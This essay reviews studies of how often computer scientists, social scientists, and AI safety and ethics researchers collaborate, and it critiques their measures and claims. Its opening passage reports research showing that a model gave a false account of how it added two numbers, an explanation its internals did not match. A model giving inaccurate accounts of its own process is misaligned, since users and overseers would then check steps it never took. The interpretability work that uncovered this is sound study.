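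Terry and colleagues also suggest showing users a *surrogate process*, a simplified account of what the AI is doing that they can edit to change the result. For example, an assistant might show the doctor an outline of the letter before writing it. This works only if the system follows the outline. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model how it had added two numbers, and its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. Its internals showed that one path had estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The answer was right, so the false explanation did no harm, but a doctor who relied on such an explanation would be checking steps the software had never taken. Interpretability researchers would have to establish that the outline matched the system's actual process before designers could safely show it to users.

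When work has no checker and no source to compare it with, people can only wait for results. The hospital can count readmissions and medication errors, and compare wards that use the assistant with wards that don't. This catches faults that no doctor noticed in any single letter, but it takes months, and some patients will be harmed in the meantime.

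## How far the disciplines and communities work together

A hospital that wants a safe discharge assistant needs people who study users and people who test models to share their findings. Two large studies from 2025 used co-authorship to measure how often such groups work together, one for computer scientists and social scientists and the other for safety and ethics researchers. Both reached pessimistic conclusions, which their data only partly support.

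### Social scientists in AI papers

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) analysed 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024 on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, often before peer review. The papers came from four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society.

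They looked up each author's earlier publications and labelled the author as a computer scientist or engineer, a natural or medical scientist, a social scientist or humanist, or a mix of two of these. They also trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise "societal" ones, which mention an ethical value such as fairness or a public issue such as misinformation. They ran it on the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

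In papers by teams of computer scientists alone, an average of 7.8% of these sentences were societal, compared with 20.9% for teams that included social scientists or humanists but no natural or medical scientists. The main research question was societal in 8% of the first group's papers and 35% of the second group's. Adjusting for year, category, team size and length reduced the gap in societal sentences from 13.1 percentage points to 5.6.

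Over the same decade, the share of all societal sentences that came from computer-science-only teams rose from 49.0% to 71.2%, while the share from teams with social scientists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

These results are compatible because a group's share depends on both how many papers it writes and what is in them. In this invented example, every paper has 100 sentences and the field grows tenfold.

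| Team | Papers, early | Societal sentences per paper, early | Share of all societal sentences, early | Papers, late | Societal sentences per paper, late | Share of all societal sentences, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 75 | 6 | 52% | 750 | 9 | 66% |
| With social scientists | 12 | 21 | 29% | 20 | 21 | 4% |
| Other mixed teams | 13 | 13 | 19% | 230 | 13 | 29% |

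Teams with social scientists write more papers than before, and each paper addresses society as much as before. Their share of papers still falls sharply because most of the field's growth comes from teams without social scientists. In the real data, the share of papers from teams with social scientists also declined.

The fall to 3.8% somewhat exaggerates the disappearance of social scientists, because the figure excludes any who worked on teams combining all three fields. Markus and colleagues counted those teams separately.

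### A slip in the text

Markus and colleagues write that interdisciplinary teams had a stable share of about 75%, but this figure almost certainly belongs to computer-science-only teams. The caption of the accompanying chart describes computer-science-only teams as the majority in every year, and the figures for societal sentences fit only that reading. Such sentences make up 7.8% of the text in papers by computer-science-only teams and roughly 14% in papers by all other teams. At those rates, computer-science-only teams would account for about 16% of all societal sentences if they wrote 25% of the papers, and about 63% if they wrote 75%. Only the second result lies within the published range of 49% to 71%.

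The trend is stronger with the corrected figure. As a rough estimate from the published shares, the average mixed-team paper had about three times as many societal sentences as the average computer-science-only paper in 2014, but only about 1.2 times as many in 2024. This assumes that computer-science-only teams wrote 75% of the papers in both years and that papers were of similar length. The estimate suggests that the ten-year averages of 20.9% and 7.8% are a poor guide to recent papers.

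### What the labels miss

The definition of a societal sentence is loose. Coders were told to count even a brief mention of a social matter, such as the use of political tweets as data. One example in their instructions is a statement that a tool could support mental health monitoring. The developers of the hospital program could have scored well by writing that they predicted spending so that very ill patients would get more help. The measure therefore counts mentions of society without assessing how well authors understand it.

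The exact levels are also less reliable than the trends. Markus and colleagues report that 26% of all sentences were societal, which is hard to reconcile with team averages between 7.8% and 20.9%. Their software failed to extract the abstract from 86% of the papers, although nearly every paper had at least one usable section.

Author labels create a different problem, because a long and successful collaboration can lower measured interdisciplinarity. An author counts as a computer scientist if at least 90% of her earlier papers are in computer science or engineering. Suppose a health economist publishes two papers in economics and then 18 with engineers, and the database files all 18 under computer science. She has reached 90%, so her next paper with the engineers counts as the work of computer scientists alone. Mixed teams still scored higher at thresholds of 80% and 75%, but the adjusted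 gap for teams with social scientists fell to less than 3 points.

Markus and colleagues wanted to study the community that builds AI, and arXiv is a sensible place to find it. But a law professor who writes about AI has little reason to post in a computer vision category. The study can therefore show that social scientists account for a shrinking share of what the technical community posts, but not that fewer of them study AI.

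By contrast, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked with people from a wider range of disciplines after 2022. Both findings may be right, because this study tracks the collaborators of individual scientists, while Markus and colleagues count AI papers by type of team.

The 2026 study also found that scientists whose papers showed heavy use of AI writing tools seemed to combine fields with less help from colleagues in those fields. An engineer can now ask a language model about health economics instead of asking a health economist, but she has to know what to ask, while an economist could point out problems she hadn't thought of.

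### Why computer scientists write more about society

Markus and colleagues offer three possible explanations but test none of them. One is that reforms have worked, including impact statements, specialised workshops and funding conditions such as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. The timing and scale fit this explanation poorly. The computer scientists' share rose fairly steadily from 2014, well before NeurIPS required impact statements or Stanford began its review, and Stanford's review reaches few projects.

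The field has probably moved from basic methods to applications. Medical imaging and translation are among the most common societal topics in the data, and engineers can work on either without asking who might be harmed. Large language models have made such applications much easier to build.

The remaining explanation is the growth of computational social science, in which researchers use computing to study social questions. Many of them have published mostly in computer science, so the study labels them computer scientists even if they know the social science well. To that extent, the trend results from the labelling.

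Whether AI research has lost anything depends on which of these explanations is right. A direct test would be to collect papers that predict patients' medical needs and record which label each team chose. If teams with a social scientist or health economist used spending as the label less often, or at least checked it against illness, those specialists would have made a difference that counting sentences cannot show.

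### Links between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

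Their main measure is *homophily*, the share of links that join people of the same group. Suppose a network has five links between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers, and two between the groups. Eight of the ten links are within a group, so homophily is 80%. Links within the group make up five of the safety researchers' seven links (71%) and three of the ethics researchers' five (60%). Both percentages are below 80% because each group's total includes the two links between the groups, while the network's total includes them only once.

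In the real network, homophily (the share of links that join researchers from the same group) was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that the overall figure would have been about 51% if the same people had linked up without regard to group, so the preference for one's own group is substantial.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. They conclude that cooperation depends on a few individuals and would be easy to disrupt.

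### How insular the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller's own classification of authors makes it hard to accept their description of the structure as "deeply insular". They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from a safety list and how many from an ethics list, then combined these scores for each author. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both lists, 27% had only safety keywords, and 22% had only ethics keywords.

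Roytburg and Miller nevertheless describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This cannot be right. The three homophily figures fit together exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups, with no third group for those who have published on both. The calculation cannot have left these mixed authors out either, because homophily would then have been 100%. A joint paper counts towards both co-authors' records, so an author with only safety papers cannot have written with one who has only ethics papers. Presumably the calculation assigned each mixed author to the side that most of their papers were on, so many of the "safety" researchers in the headline figure have probably also written about ethics.

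The same overlap between labels and links also raises homophily because a joint paper counts towards both co-authors' labels. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is the same paper, so they are likely to get the same label whatever they think about AI. The researchers checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that check does not remove this effect. They could have labelled each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

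Keywords can also exaggerate how much authors mix the two subjects. The safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on fairness in hiring that mentions validation could count as mixed. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "meaningful human control" is on the ethics list, although both communities work on both topics. A language model checked whether each paper was relevant and agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time. But the split between safety and ethics came from the keywords, so 51% is a rough figure.

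The claim about the 5% has more serious problems. The published table covers the best-connected 5% of authors, not papers. The shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers passed through these authors 88.1% of the time, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels. In any network with a few very prolific authors, most chains will pass through them, so nearly all of the concentration is unrelated to whether researchers work on safety or ethics.

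Removing people from the network also doesn't show much about how fragile the connection is. The share of chains passing through the top 1% of authors dropped from 58% to zero once the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so removing 100 removes all of them. The share fell to zero in the shuffled network too.

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five links could connect.

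| Pair of authors | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, with labels shuffled | 21.5% |

Safety and ethics researchers are less well connected to each other than chance would predict. But an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five co-authorship links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. With chains of seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and same-side pairs is no longer statistically significant. The data show that researchers clearly prefer co-authors from their own side, though many people in the field publish on both subjects.

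Some of that preference may come from where people work. Researchers usually write with colleagues, and much safety research takes place in companies. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counted the arXiv papers on AI that had both academic and industry authors, and compared that count with the number expected if authors paired up at random. The ratio of actual to expected papers stayed below one in every month from January 2021 to December 2025. In human-computer interaction it rose a little but remained well below one. A study comparing safety and ethics researchers who work for the same type of employer could show how much of the divide has other causes.

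The conference data may also understate the divide, because they leave out people who seldom submit to conferences.

### The culture of AI safety

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that overlapping communities interested in threats to human survival and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have merged into one AI safety community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might come across these ideas in a reading group, get career advice from the same network, join an AI company and read safety research on the community's forums.

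This helps explain why a shared research topic may not bring people together. A sociologist who studies how doctors supervise AI could be useful to someone working on scalable oversight, but the two may never read the same website. Ahmed and colleagues did not study the AI ethics community in as much depth, so their work cannot show whether that community is any more open.

The separation also has practical causes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many safety researchers find conferences too slow and universities too short of computing power. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding mainstream venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

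Working this way lets researchers share results quickly but gives outsiders less chance to find mistakes. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. The article also reports that funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on the transition to very powerful AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

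"AI safety" covers much more than this community's work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. Other common subjects were badly specified requirements and the difficulty of monitoring systems. Papers on existential risk belonged to the least common of eight categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research continues ordinary engineering work on reliability, and that treating it as mainly about human extinction may put off people who could contribute.

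The search terms probably influenced that result, because they included any word beginning with "robust", which brings in a lot of standard work on accuracy. The review also left out the forums where Ahmed and colleagues found much of the community's discussion, and its search ended in November 2023. Both accounts can be true if a close-knit community with a distinctive outlook exists within a much larger body of technical work that uses the same name.

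Some philosophers want the term "AI safety" to cover more. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against a sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Both groups worked on explaining models, faulty benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse. Their methods differed more. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did, and only safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning. Combining these methods could be useful for the discharge assistant, since patients and family doctors might help decide which omissions a monitor should look for.

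Safety abstracts have also become more similar to the average ethics abstract over time. This could mean that safety researchers are taking up social questions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike. Even if the subjects are converging, the two groups may not be working together.

The 2026 study calls one polite version of this "compartmentalized coexistence". Both sides attend the same events, but one works on fairness and the other on alignment, and nobody studies how the two interact. An institute with separate technical and social divisions could easily settle into this arrangement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer joint work on shared problems, with open discussion of the disagreements that remain. They suggest that joint doctoral programmes, mixed teams that test models for weaknesses, and shared standards for peer review could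 encourage this, but leave open which would work best.

### What co-authorship can show about institutes

These studies cannot show whether institutes help, because none compares researchers inside an institute with similar researchers outside one. Institutes became common after 2019, and Markus and colleagues found no significant change in the share of computer-science-only teams over the decade. Institutes are probably too small to change that share noticeably, even if they succeed. If they influenced 500 of the 20,000 papers in a year and raised the share of mixed teams among those papers from 25% to 50%, the share for the whole field would rise only from 25% to 25.6%.

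Counting co-authors also misses much of what institutes do. A panellist in Stanford's ethics review can persuade a team to change its design but is not named on the paper. An ethicist who talks an engineer out of using a bad label may only be thanked in the acknowledgements. Conversely, a social scientist can be listed as an author after advising on a single paragraph.

A joint paper does not show that the collaboration went well. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026), which draws lessons for AI research from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, reports frequent friction in interdisciplinary AI projects and many participants dissatisfied with earlier ones. Its evidence includes informal conversations, which cannot show how common these problems are. But an institute that counts joint papers as successes would not find out which of its researchers never want to collaborate this way again.

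Researchers could test the effect of an institute's grants in the same way as company grants, by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Stanford HAI knows which seed-grant proposals narrowly missed out, so researchers could count each applicant's co-authors from other fields in the three years before and after the decision. If the grants bring disciplines together, the winners should gain more of these co-authors than the narrow losers. HAI awards about 25 grants a year, so five years would provide about 125 funded projects, enough to detect a large effect but perhaps not a small one. The researchers would also need to read the proposals and resulting papers, and interview some of the teams, to find out whether the new colleagues had changed a label, a dataset or a test.
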